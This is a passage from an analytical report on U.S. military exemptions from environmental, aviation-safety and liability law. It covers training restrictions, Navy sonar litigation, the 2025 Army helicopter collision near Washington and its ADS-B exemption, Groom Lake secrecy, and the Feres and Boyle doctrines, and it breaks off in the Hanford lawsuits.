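People had sued over munitions, as the Pentagon said, but it could not give GAO an example of a citizen's lawsuit under waste law that had affected training. The Army itself imposed the firing restrictions at Eagle River Flats, a range in Alaska, in 1991 after an assessment linked white phosphorus shells to waterfowl deaths.

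### Did the laws harm readiness?

In 2002, 2003 and 2008, GAO, Congress's auditor, examined how environmental law affects military training and readiness, and it reached similar conclusions each time. In 2002 it found that environmental rules had affected training at some bases, while the Pentagon's readiness reports showed forces in good condition overall. In 2003 it told Congress that "encroachment", the Pentagon's word for outside pressures on training, had affected every base it visited in the mainland United States. Environmental law was one of these pressures; others included urban growth and competition for radio frequencies. The Pentagon still had no broad measure of the effect on readiness.

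For the 2008 study, auditors visited 17 training sites and read readiness reports from fiscal years 2006 and 2007. They chose sites with known problems, so their examples probably overstate how much the laws disrupted a typical base.

Some of the disruption was substantial. Officials at Camp Pendleton, in California, said that Marines could use only about one of the base's 17 miles of beach for major amphibious landings because of protected species and other restrictions. At an Arizona bombing range, officials cancelled 72 of 878 F-16 training exercises in 2004 because Sonoran pronghorn, an endangered antelope-like animal, had wandered into the target area. The Navy had to cancel special-warfare training eight times in about three years because of new bald eagle nests in Maryland.

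More often, trainers adapted. Marines planted flags on the beach to represent foxholes instead of digging them, so they got no practice at digging. Drivers at a base in Washington State crossed creeks by bridge to protect salmon. Elsewhere, trainers told units to treat a protected area as a minefield or holy ground, which has some training value because troops abroad have to avoid such places too.

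The readiness reports did not mention these problems. When Army, Navy and Marine Corps commanders reported that their units had too little training, they blamed causes such as shortages of people or equipment. GAO did not review the Air Force's reports, but Air Force officials said those reports generally did not mention environmental restrictions either.

Pentagon officials replied that the reports missed the real damage. A unit can complete every required task and still have trained under conditions unlike those in war. They argued that doing this repeatedly could leave troops ill-prepared and vulnerable in combat. They admitted that the effect was hard to measure.

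The officials had a point, since commanders did not have to report environmental restrictions and many left them out because they had found some way to finish the training. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that training was as good as before. It is better evidence against a severe problem, because commanders could add comments and used them to complain about other things.

The Pentagon also had time to collect better data. GAO recommended improvements in 2002, but the armed services were still developing their systems six years later. Officials at several Army bases complained that the Army's new system exaggerated the restrictions, and the auditors found that the system's data did not match the land actually available at two bases.

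Poor maintenance, as well as environmental law, degraded the training ranges. In 2005 GAO found poor conditions at every range it visited, including broken communications systems and tank trails that vehicles could not use. The Pentagon had underfunded range maintenance for years, and exemptions from environmental law would not have fixed that.

### Navy sonar and the exemptions of 2006 to 2008

The Pentagon's argument about realistic training was strongest for sonar. A modern diesel-electric submarine is almost silent, so a ship that only listens may not hear it. Active sonar sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes from the submarine's hull. The sound can disturb whales and dolphins. Campaigners said it could cause permanent hearing loss and decompression sickness, and linked it to mass strandings.

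The Navy replied that it had used mid-frequency sonar off southern California for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal. But it probably would not have seen many of the animals it injured, because beaked whales, which seem to be especially vulnerable, dive deep and spend little time at the surface.

In 2006 a court order kept the Navy from using mid-frequency active sonar for three days during a large exercise near Hawaii. That June the Pentagon exempted major sonar training from the Marine Mammal Protection Act for six months, and in January 2007 it granted another exemption for two years. Both required safeguards. Under the second, ships had to post lookouts, reduce sonar power when a marine mammal came within 1,000 yards, reduce it further at 500 yards and switch it off at 200 yards.

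Navy officials told GAO that the Navy had needed the exemptions mainly because it had not prepared environmental impact statements for its training areas. If so, much of the conflict came from the Navy's delay in preparing those statements, although the campaigners also wanted stronger safeguards.

An exemption from one law does not free the military from the others. The Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups sued over 14 military exercises planned off southern California between February 2007 and January 2009, citing the National Environmental Policy Act, the Coastal Zone Management Act and other laws. In January 2008 a federal judge allowed the remaining exercises to continue under six extra restrictions.

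President Bush then waived the coastal law. He could not waive the environmental-review law, so the White House Council on Environmental Quality approved "alternative arrangements" under a regulation for emergencies. The judge ruled that no emergency existed. The Ninth Circuit (2008), the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the restrictions and also doubted that there was an emergency, because the Navy had known since it first planned the exercises that it had to review them.

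### Winter v. NRDC

The Navy accepted four of the six restrictions and challenged the other two in the Supreme Court. One required the Navy to switch off sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a ship. The other required it to reduce sonar power by 6 decibels, or 75%, during "surface ducting", when temperature differences in the water trap sound near the surface and make deep submarines harder to find.

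In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), Chief Justice John Roberts and four other U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the Navy and removed both restrictions. They did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law, but wrote that even if it had, the public interest in realistic training "plainly outweighs" the plaintiffs' interest in studying and watching marine mammals.

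Roberts relied heavily on the testimony of senior officers, who called sonar a "highly perishable skill" that crews had to practise in realistic conditions. Training for one simulated attack could take days to set up, and switching off the sonar at the wrong moment could waste all that preparation. He also noted that increasing the shutdown distance from 200 to 2,200 yards makes the shutdown area more than 100 times larger.

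That comparison is correct but exaggerates the change. The Navy had already agreed to cut sonar power by 75% when an animal was within 1,000 yards, so the area in which an animal would prevent a ship from using full power grew less than fivefold. The larger zone was still a burden, because a ship can at least sometimes keep tracking a submarine at reduced power but loses it when the sonar is off.

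The appeals court had doubted that either restriction would do much damage. In eight earlier exercises the Navy had switched off its sonar 27 times, in several cases when the animal was well beyond 200 yards. It had also certified groups of warships for deployment although they had never trained in surface ducting. Roberts answered that the earlier shutdowns had come at unimportant moments in the exercises. He also thought that the rarity of surface ducting made it especially important for crews to practice in it when they could. His answer on surface ducting is persuasive, but the certifications show that the Navy could deploy ships without that training.

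The harm to animals was just as uncertain. The appeals court had used the Navy's figures to forecast 564 physical injuries and 170,000 disturbances of behaviour. The first number matches two years of the Navy's estimates for common dolphins (8 a year) and beaked whales (274 a year). The Navy had predicted only temporary effects on the whales, but counted all of these effects as injuries to be cautious. So the Navy did not expect lasting harm from about 97% of the "injuries", though it also knew little about how sonar affects beaked whales.

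Roberts wrote that military interests "do not always trump other considerations", but he did not consider this case close. Judges can do little to check an admiral's claim about what crews need to practise, and Roberts told them to give such claims great deference. A military resisting a safety rule in court therefore does better arguing that the rule weakens its forces than that it is expensive.

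Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice David Souter, dissented. She pointed out that the Navy planned to finish its impact statement in January 2009, a month after the last exercise and too late to affect the training. If the Navy had done the study first, she argued, the law would not have interrupted the exercises. The Navy could also have asked Congress for an exemption, as the military had done for low-level flight training. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the majority that the judge's restrictions should be lifted, but wanted to keep some conditions until the Navy had finished its study.

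### Sonar rules since 2008

The two-year exemption expired in January 2009. That month the National Marine Fisheries Service issued regulations that let the Navy train with sonar off southern California under the ordinary permit system, which limits how many animals the Navy may disturb or injure and requires safeguards.

In 2015 a federal judge in Hawaii ruled that the fisheries service had broken the law by approving a later round of training. In a settlement, the Navy agreed to limit sonar and explosives in certain habitats off Hawaii and southern California. In 2018 Congress allowed military permits of this kind to last seven years instead of five.

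The Navy's return to the permit system suggests that it had needed the earlier exemptions mainly to gain time for its environmental studies. It doesn't show whether the Navy could have trained adequately under the original law, because Congress had already made permits easier to get in 2003, when it narrowed the definition of harassment and told regulators to consider the effect on readiness.

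## Military aircraft and civil aviation rules

Military aircraft can endanger civilians because they often share airspace with airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the traffic rules for American airspace, but it does not decide whether a military aircraft is safe to fly. It has also let the armed forces turn off a broadcast that shows other pilots where their aircraft are.

### Public aircraft and military airworthiness

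American law divides aircraft into "civil" and "public". A public aircraft is, roughly, one that a government uses for government work, and the armed forces' aircraft qualify unless they are flying commercially. Only civil aircraft need an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that an aircraft matches an FAA-approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. Public aircraft, such as Army helicopters, therefore don't need a waiver from this requirement.

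Public aircraft must still follow most traffic rules. An Army pilot, like a private pilot, needs a controller's permission to cross the airspace around a big airport. The armed forces therefore need a specific exception to disregard a traffic rule, but not to disregard certification requirements.

The services certify their own aircraft instead. Their engineers work from a shared handbook of airworthiness criteria, which they adapt to each type of aircraft, and an official in the service decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A separate system makes some sense because civil standards do not cover dropping bombs or landing on a ship, and a service may reasonably accept risks in a fighter that no airline could accept with passengers aboard. But the services are still regulating themselves, and an aircraft flying over a city puts people on the ground at risk as well as its crew.

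Each service also has a safety centre that collects accident reports and looks for patterns. After a serious crash, a service typically holds two inquiries. A safety board tries to find the cause and keeps witness statements confidential so that people will speak freely, while a legal investigation gathers evidence that the service can use in court or make public. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates civil accidents, including collisions between civil and military aircraft. The services investigate crashes that involve only their own aircraft.

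The NTSB's preliminary report on the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington shows the separate civil and military systems. For the airliner, it lists a registration number and the part of the federal regulations that governed the flight. It lists the helicopter as "UNREG" and the rules it flew under as "Armed Forces".

### Noise and engine emissions

The FAA sets noise limits that an aircraft design must meet to get a civil certificate. The EPA sets limits on engine exhaust, which the FAA also enforces through its certificates. Military aircraft don't need these certificates, so neither set of limits applies to them.

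This exclusion means fighters don't have to sacrifice performance to reduce noise. Airliners are quieter partly because their wide engines move a lot of air fairly slowly, but a fighter needs a narrow engine to fly faster than sound. A fighter that met the noise limits for airliners would therefore be much less capable. The argument for the exclusion is weaker for transports and tankers. For example, the exclusion covers the Air Force's KC-46 tanker even though it is based on the Boeing 767 airliner.

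People who live near an air base cannot demand that its jets meet a noise standard. The Pentagon maps the noise around its bases and advises local governments not to allow houses in the loudest areas, which restricts building rather than aircraft noise. States cannot set their own exhaust limits for military engines either, because the Clean Air Act bars them from adopting any aircraft emission standard that differs from the federal one. The main remaining check is the environmental review that the military must do before it moves a noisier aircraft to a base.

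### How position broadcasting works

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B, has two parts. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second. ADS-B In receives the broadcasts of other aircraft and usually shows them on a cockpit screen. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the Washington collision, explains that ADS-B is more precise than radar and works where radar cannot reach.

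Pilots need help spotting aircraft on a collision course because these aircraft barely seem to move against the background. In testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) cited a model of how soon pilots see each other in daylight. In that model, when two aircraft close at 120 knots, the chance that a pilot has seen the other aircraft reaches 85% only 12 seconds before they collide.

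Since January 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace, including the airspace around the busiest airports. It has never required ADS-B In. An aircraft equipped with ADS-B Out must keep transmitting unless a controller orders the pilot to stop because the transmission would interfere with air traffic control, or the FAA allows it to stop during a "sensitive government mission".

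The armed forces wanted an exception because the location signals from aircraft are mostly unencrypted, so anyone can follow an aircraft on a tracking app. In 2018 the FAA and the Pentagon agreed that certain military aircraft did not have to transmit them. Congress then wrote the exemption into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

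The security concern is reasonable for some flights. The Army battalion involved in the 2025 collision carries senior leaders and practises for emergencies. Someone who recorded even its training flights for a few months could learn where helicopters would collect those leaders in a crisis.

### How widely the Army used the exception

The FAA had meant the military exemption for rare circumstances, according to Shepardson, but senators said the military rarely, if ever, used ADS-B on training flights around Washington. Brigadier General Matthew Braman, the Army's director of aviation, told the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2025 that the exemption should not be used for routine flights. In a letter to him the next month, the committee cited a report of a 2023 Army statement that the aviation brigade at Fort Belvoir, near Washington, turned off ADS-B Out for "100 percent of missions"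 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025).

That figure comes second-hand from a member of Congress describing what the Army had said, but other evidence is consistent with it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *The DOD helicopter involved in January's fatal DCA accident*, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that her office had heard of military aircraft flying without ADS-B Out at funerals in Arlington Cemetery and at a recruiting event at Howard University. People at these events could see the aircraft, so it is unclear what secret the Army was protecting by not broadcasting the aircraft's position to airliners.

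The policy was in an August 2024 Army memo. When senators asked for the memo, Braman would not promise to provide it and cited the investigation into the collision. According to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the same hearing that the investigation was no obstacle. The Army handed the memo over in April 2025, after Senator Ted Cruz threatened a subpoena, according to Reuters' *US Army turns over helicopter safety memo to Congress* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reports that under the memo, sensitive missions could include carrying a senior leader or training for an emergency. Those categories could cover almost all the missions of a unit whose main job is carrying senior leaders.

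### The collision of 29 January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac River past Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The flight was the pilot's annual test with night-vision goggles. American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita, Kansas, was about to land.

The helicopter was on Route 4, an FAA helicopter route along the river's east bank that passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying close to the bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path, and less if it strayed towards the middle of the river.

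The controller asked the jet's crew to switch to runway 33 to make room for departures. He told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to that runway, but they did not hear the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. The instructor on the helicopter said he could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. The instructor had probably not picked out the right aircraft among several sets of lights.

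About 17 seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet. One of them pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which blocked the instruction. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers on the helicopter. The helicopter was 78 feet above the route's altitude limit, slightly more than the intended vertical gap between the aircraft.

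### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB mainly blamed the FAA. The board said the probable cause was the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route or act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to avoid each other by eye.

They also listed three more direct causes. The helicopter crew did not keep clear of the jet. The controllers were overloaded, partly because one person was handling both helicopters and airliners. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be, so the crew flew too high.

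Five other factors contributed:

- Neither aircraft had a warning system that could alert its crew effectively at that height.
- Too many flights were arriving at the airport, often in bunches, which strained the controllers.
- The Army had not finished setting up a safety management system, which should have noticed that its helicopters often flew above the route's limit.
- The FAA had not followed its own safety system or earlier NTSB recommendations, including one on ADS-B In.
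- The FAA, the Army and the airlines did not share and analyse safety data effectively.

The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, and the Pentagon considered its route sensitive enough to exempt it from doing so. The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident, because the controller could already see the helicopter on radar and the jet lacked the ADS-B In equipment needed to receive the signal.

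The crew also seem to have tried to broadcast. About eight minutes before the collision, they switched the transponder to the mode that should have turned on ADS-B Out, even though Army procedures told crews not to change modes in flight. The transponder did not broadcast because its settings were wrong. Homendy told Congress that investigators could find no ADS-B data from that helicopter since the Army installed the transponder in April 2023. Press accounts that attribute the lack of a broadcast to security concerns, such as *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026), are therefore incomplete.

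The exception may still have done some indirect harm. Because the fleet often flies without broadcasting, a missing signal doesn't look like a fault, which may help explain why nobody noticed the broken transponder for almost two years. The NTSB also noted that an aircraft involved in a close call is harder to identify months later if it was not broadcasting. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two of the routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an aeroplane 348 times.

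The Army did not know this. It did not collect flight data from its helicopters to look for such problems, and pilots in the brigade had not filed a single hazard report in the year before the crash. Until shortly before the crash, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. The law requires airlines to run a safety management system, and they typically employ several people full-time to do it. Pentagon rules required much of the same work, but the Army had not complied.

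An outside regulator would not necessarily have prevented the crash. The airline had the system that the law required and still missed the danger. The FAA had far more data than the airline or the Army, and its own controllers had suggested moving Route 4 after a near miss in 2013. The stronger criticism of the military arrangement is that the Army exposed people outside it to risks they had no say in. Passengers on flight 5342 could not have known that Army helicopters passed under the runway approach. Investigators interviewed four pilots from the airline's Washington base, and two had never heard of the helicopter routes.

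### The narrower exception that was available

The Army could have kept much of the secrecy it wanted at less risk. A crew could leave its broadcast off near a sensitive landing site and turn it on before reaching the airport, which is probably what this crew meant to do. The brigade's commander said crews were banned from changing modes because doing so took a pilot's eyes off the sky for too long. But according to the operator's manual, switching on the relevant mode took two button presses. The NTSB recommended that the services let crews turn the broadcast on in flight.

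Receiving ADS-B signals is probably more important than sending them. In an NTSB simulation, a suitable ADS-B In system would have given the jet's pilots their first warning 59 seconds before the collision. The system on board announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, without announcing where to look, and was designed not to issue climb or descend instructions so near the ground. The helicopter pilots had tablets that could have shown the jet 48 seconds before impact, but the pilots were probably too busy to look down, and the tablets could not sound an alert in their helmets.

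ADS-B In only receives signals, so it does not reveal an aircraft's position. Secrecy can justify exempting a helicopter from broadcasting, but not from carrying a receiver. For the military, the main burden of a receiver requirement is the cost of compliance.

### The response in Congress

The FAA closed the dangerous part of Route 4 in March 2025. That spring, its acting head said the agency was requiring ADS-B around the airport. Changing the exemption was up to Congress.

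The defence authorisation act of December 2025 requires military helicopters training near Washington to warn nearby airliners in a way that works with the airliners' existing collision-warning systems. A service secretary can waive this on national-security grounds after assessing the risk. The requirement is weak even without a waiver, because the Black Hawk, which the jet's warning system did detect, would apparently have met it.

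The Senate passed a much stricter bill that month without opposition. The ROTOR Act, which Cruz introduced and Cantwell co-sponsored, would require ADS-B In on civilian and military aircraft, repeal the fiscal 2019 exemption and override the 2018 agreement. The FAA could then excuse only aircraft on sensitive government missions from broadcasting. This change would matter only if someone outside the Army decided which missions were sensitive, since the Army had apparently applied that label very broadly.

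The Pentagon endorsed the bill in December and turned against it on 23 February 2026, the day before the House voted. It said the bill would create "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks". According to Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Senate's text left out several changes the two sides had discussed. Cruz and Cantwell replied that the bill already had exceptions for certain classified flights.

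The House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. Roll Call's *Senate aviation safety bill rejected by House* (2026) reports that the only Democrat to vote no, Lizzie Fletcher of Texas, had been voting against bills brought up under this procedure to protest how Congress was working. The bill would have passed with her vote, but the Pentagon's objection probably mattered more, since the Republican chairmen of the transportation and armed services committees repeated it on the floor and 132 Republicans voted no.

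The House later passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, 396 to 10. According to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, the bill would require military aircraft to have collision-prevention technology by 2031, with exceptions for fighters, bombers, drones and other special-mission aircraft. Because these exceptions depend on the type of aircraft, a fighter on an ordinary flight past a busy airport could still be exempt. The Senate's exception fits the security argument better because it depends on the mission.

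The NTSB at first said the House bill fell short, then accepted an amended version as a way to carry out its recommendations. The victims' families remained opposed, arguing that the bill relied on technology that was not ready to install, so operators would ask for waivers and Congress would come under pressure to delay the deadline.

The Army's own investigation then helped the Senate's side. Lieutenant General Michael McCurry finished it in May 2026, but it became public only in October, when the families received a copy and distributed it. McCurry recommended off-the-shelf ADS-B In receivers for all flights over dense cities, and broadcasting around Washington and the country's busiest airports. His recommendations do not represent the Pentagon's position and are less extensive than the Senate bill's requirements, but it is hard for the Pentagon to argue that these measures are impractical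 when an Army general has recommended them. The Army said it was acting on his recommendations, and its steps so far included inspecting the transponder settings of all 3,585 of its helicopters.

Congress wrote the exemption into law years before the crash, and the bills to narrow it all came afterwards. The Army's reported statement of 2023 suggests that at least some officials and politicians could have known how routinely it flew without broadcasting its aircraft's positions. The exemption became a political problem only after the crash killed 67 people, although the NTSB did not think the exemption had caused their deaths.

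On 17 November 2026, Cruz and Cantwell announced a deal with the House to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the rules for military aircraft were still under negotiation the next day. Cruz thought the bill could pass before the end of the year. If it does not, lawmakers will have to start again in 2027, according to Roll Call.

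## Secrecy, immunity from lawsuits and compensation

Congress voted for the exemption that lets Army helicopters fly without broadcasting their positions. Sometimes a safety rule applies to the armed forces with no exemption but still goes unenforced, because the evidence is secret or because the people the rule was meant to protect cannot sue.

### Groom Lake

The Air Force's secret base at Groom Lake, Nevada, is commonly known as Area 51. Former workers and their families alleged that the government burned hazardous waste there in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They blamed the fumes for cancers, skin rashes and breathing problems, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that defends journalists' access to information.

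The federal hazardous waste law, which lets citizens sue over violations, applied to the base. The workers brought two suits in 1994. In one, a group including Helen Frost, a worker's widow, accused the Air Force of storing and disposing of waste illegally. In the other, Stella Kasza and others accused the EPA of failing to inspect the base and publish the results.

The Air Force responded to Frost by invoking the state secrets privilege, a rule of evidence that lets the government keep military secrets out of a lawsuit. The head of the department must claim it personally, and a judge must agree that there is a "reasonable danger" of exposing such secrets. The privilege is then absolute, however badly the other side needs the evidence. Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed it on 21 February 1995, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1996). She listed ten categories of secrets,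 including "security sensitive environmental data".

The Air Force then argued that nobody could present evidence on whether the base had any hazardous waste. Without such evidence, Frost could not prove a waste violation. She called the argument absurd, since the Air Force had by then given the EPA an inventory of the site. The Air Force relied on the "mosaic theory", which holds that an enemy can combine facts that are harmless on their own to learn something damaging. An engineer might infer from a list of discarded solvents, for example, what sort of aircraft coating the base was testing.

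In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the Ninth Circuit judges read the Air Force's classified statements in private and accepted its argument. Judge Pamela Rymer wrote that the very subject of Frost's suit was a state secret, so no trial could take place. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal that November, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998).

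Kasza's suit achieved more. After she filed it, EPA staff inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995, and Nevada officials with security clearances received the inspection report. The trial judge then ruled that the waste law had no exception for classified information, so the EPA would have to publish the report unless the president exempted the base. President Clinton exempted it on 29 September 1995.

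Clinton's exemption, as published in the Federal Register (1995), covered only provisions that would require the disclosure of classified information. President Bush made the same "paramount interest" finding in *Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location Near Groom Lake, Nevada* (White House, 2002) and renewed the exemption again in September 2003. He reported the exemption to Congress in *Message to the Congress on the United States Air Force Operating Location* (Bush, 2003), although the duty to report such exemptions had ended in 2000.

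Neither president excused the base from the rules on storing or burning waste. Widnall's declaration hurt the workers' case far more than the exemption did, and it needed no presidential signature, annual renewal or notice to Congress. Frost argued that Congress had made the presidential exemption the only way to keep waste data secret. The court replied that an exemption frees a site from a rule, while the privilege keeps evidence out of court.

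The distinction is sound, but it lets a department avoid the more accountable procedure. Judge Wallace Tashima wrote separately that secrecy was proper at Groom Lake but should require a presidential order, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Toxic data at Area 51 ruled confidential*. His approach would have protected the same secrets while making an elected official answer for them every year.

The EPA's visit is good evidence that inspectors with clearances can examine even a very secret site. But it did little for the workers, because it took place more than a decade after the alleged burning and the court declined to order reports on earlier years.

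### Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii

The EPA could at least check what the Air Force was doing at Groom Lake. In an earlier case about nuclear weapons in Hawaii, the U.S. Supreme Court left it to the Navy to check its own compliance with environmental law.

In the late 1970s the Navy built 48 earth-covered ammunition stores at West Loch, on Oahu. They could hold nuclear weapons, but Navy rules forbade anyone to confirm or deny that they did. The Navy had concluded that construction would not significantly affect the environment, so it wrote no impact statement. Local campaigners sued, pointing out that three air facilities were nearby and that the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident.

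An appeals court proposed a compromise in which the Navy would publish a "hypothetical" statement on what could happen if it stored nuclear weapons at West Loch, without saying whether it planned to. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court rejected the idea because Congress had never provided for such a document.

Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to publish impact statements only to the extent that the Freedom of Information Act does, and that act exempts classified material. The Navy might still have to write a statement for its own use, but only if it proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch. Building a place that could hold them was not enough. Whether the Navy had proposed to store them was secret, so a court could not determine whether it had to write a statement, let alone whether it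 had complied. Rehnquist therefore called the Navy's compliance "beyond judicial scrutiny".

Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but stressed that the military must still write impact statements for secret projects and release any parts it can safely separate. His reading is better for the public, although it still leaves the Navy to decide which parts are separable. A federal court in California soon applied the majority's reasoning to another naval weapons store, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982).

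The hypothetical statement was a sensible idea, since it would have told people on Oahu about the risk without revealing where the weapons were. Rehnquist did not claim that it would have given away a secret. Congress could have authorised such statements after the ruling.

### Service members and the Feres rule

Secrecy makes it hard to prove that the government broke a rule. Sovereign immunity may still prevent people who can prove it from collecting damages.

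The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allowed people to sue the United States for its employees' negligence much as they could sue a private employer. Four years later, in *Feres v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue under the Act for injuries that arise in the course of military service.

The test depends on who was hurt and what they were doing, not on how careless the government was. Suppose an Army mechanic forgets to tighten a wheel, and it comes off and hits a soldier on duty and a visiting plumber. The plumber can sue the United States, but the soldier cannot. Soldiers can claim disability benefits, but those come from a general programme that does not require anyone to establish fault.

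### Allen and the people downwind

Civilians face a different obstacle, the government's immunity for any "discretionary function". Congress kept this immunity even where officials abuse their discretion, and it did not define the phrase.

Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded more than 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over some 500 deaths and injuries they blamed on fallout. A federal judge in Utah tried 24 sample claims and found the government liable for nine. He found that officials had not measured people's exposure properly or warned them adequately. They had decided not to test milk, for instance, "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

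In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Utah and neighbouring states, overturned all nine verdicts. Congress had told the commission to protect public health but left it to decide how, so the safety plans were a matter of discretion. The plaintiffs could win only by showing that someone had disobeyed a specific instruction, such as an order to take a particular radiation reading, and they found no instance of this. Judge James Logan wrote that the government's plans could "probably" have been better, but that this was not enough to make it liable.

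Under this test, vague rules protect the government from lawsuits better than specific ones. If the commission had ordered its staff to sample milk from every dairy after each nuclear test, the government could have been liable for damages when they failed to do so, but an instruction to take suitable precautions would have created very little liability. Agencies that write their own safety rules therefore also influence when people can sue them. The Energy Department's recent change from "prohibited" to "should be avoided" in its reactor rules could also make it harder to sue.

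Judge Monroe McKay agreed that Supreme Court precedent required the result, but he thought it made the Tort Claims Act "largely a false promise in all but 'fender benders'". That is too strong, because in a suit over injuries to 220 workers at the Nevada test site, Judge William Norris and two colleagues refused to let the government use the same exception to end the case before trial. But uranium miners who said officials had failed to warn them about radiation also lost because of the exception.

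### Boyle and the makers of defective equipment

An injured soldier who cannot sue the Army may try to sue the company that made the equipment. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that Sikorsky, the manufacturer, had designed the escape hatch badly because it opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

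In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court created a "government contractor defence" by five votes to four. A supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

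Suppose the Army buys a truck whose fuel tank bursts in side collisions and burns the driver. The manufacturer meets the first condition if Army engineers approved a drawing showing the tank in that position. If the contract merely called for an 80-gallon tank, the company chose the position itself and the driver can sue. The second condition fails if the factory used thinner steel than the drawing specified. The third fails if the company's crash tests revealed the danger and it didn't tell the Army, which didn't already know. If the company meets all three conditions, the driver can't recover from it, and *Feres* prevents him from suing the Army.

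Justice Antonin Scalia argued that military designs often trade safety for combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess an official's decision to make that trade. If they could, manufacturers would pass the cost of verdicts on to the government through higher prices. The argument is good when an official has actually made such a choice, as when the Army positions a fuel tank to leave room for armour.

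But the defence does not require proof of any such choice. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that approval might be a "rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. The three conditions do not require a court to consider whether a safer design would have reduced performance, so the defence covers a hatch that would have cost nothing to fix as well as one whose redesign would have slowed the helicopter. The third condition requires a company to disclose only the dangers it knows about, so a company that runs fewer crash tests has less to disclose, although it risks losing customers if its trucks repeatedly catch fire.

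The defence does not apply if the government orders stock helicopters by model number, because it has not chosen the hatch design. People can then sue the manufacturer as usual. A company that sells its ordinary civilian product to the armed forces therefore gets much less protection than one that builds to a military design.

### The limit the Court set in 2026

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court confirmed that doing military work does not by itself make a contractor immune from lawsuits. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan blew himself up there, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted the bomber and suffered permanent brain injuries.

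The Army concluded that Fluor was primarily responsible. Fluor was supposed to escort the man around the base and keep him in constant view, but its staff relied on a sign-out sheet and lost track of him for nearly an hour. They had also lent him tools that he did not need for his job, and he used them to make the bomb.

Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from combat operations. The Supreme Court reversed in April 2026, by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the very thing the plaintiff complains of, and Fluor had allegedly disobeyed the government's instructions.

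Hencely can now continue his case against Fluor, but the military may also be at fault. It screened the bomber, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban and approved him anyway. *Feres* would almost certainly stop Hencely from suing the government over that.

### The Hanford neighbours' lawsuits

People who lived near Hanford had a legal advantage over those downwind of the bomb tests. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on liability for nuclear accidents, let them sue the companies that had run the plutonium plants. Starting in 1990, more than 2,000 residents sued for damages over cancers and other diseases that they blamed on Hanford's radioactive iodine.

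The Price-Anderson Act also indemnifies contractors, meaning the government pays the damages they owe and their approved legal costs. Congress included this indemnity so that companies would agree to do nuclear work. It let neighbours seek compensation without bankrupting a contractor, but it also gave contractors less financial reason to be careful. In 1988 Congress introduced fines for nuclear contractors, which restore some of that incentive.

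The companies raised the contractor defence and had a sympathetic case. DuPont had reluctantly taken the job during the war for a fee of one dollar. Its successor, General Electric, also agreed to make no profit. General Electric asked to cool fuel for longer to reduce the iodine, but the Atomic Energy Commission refused.

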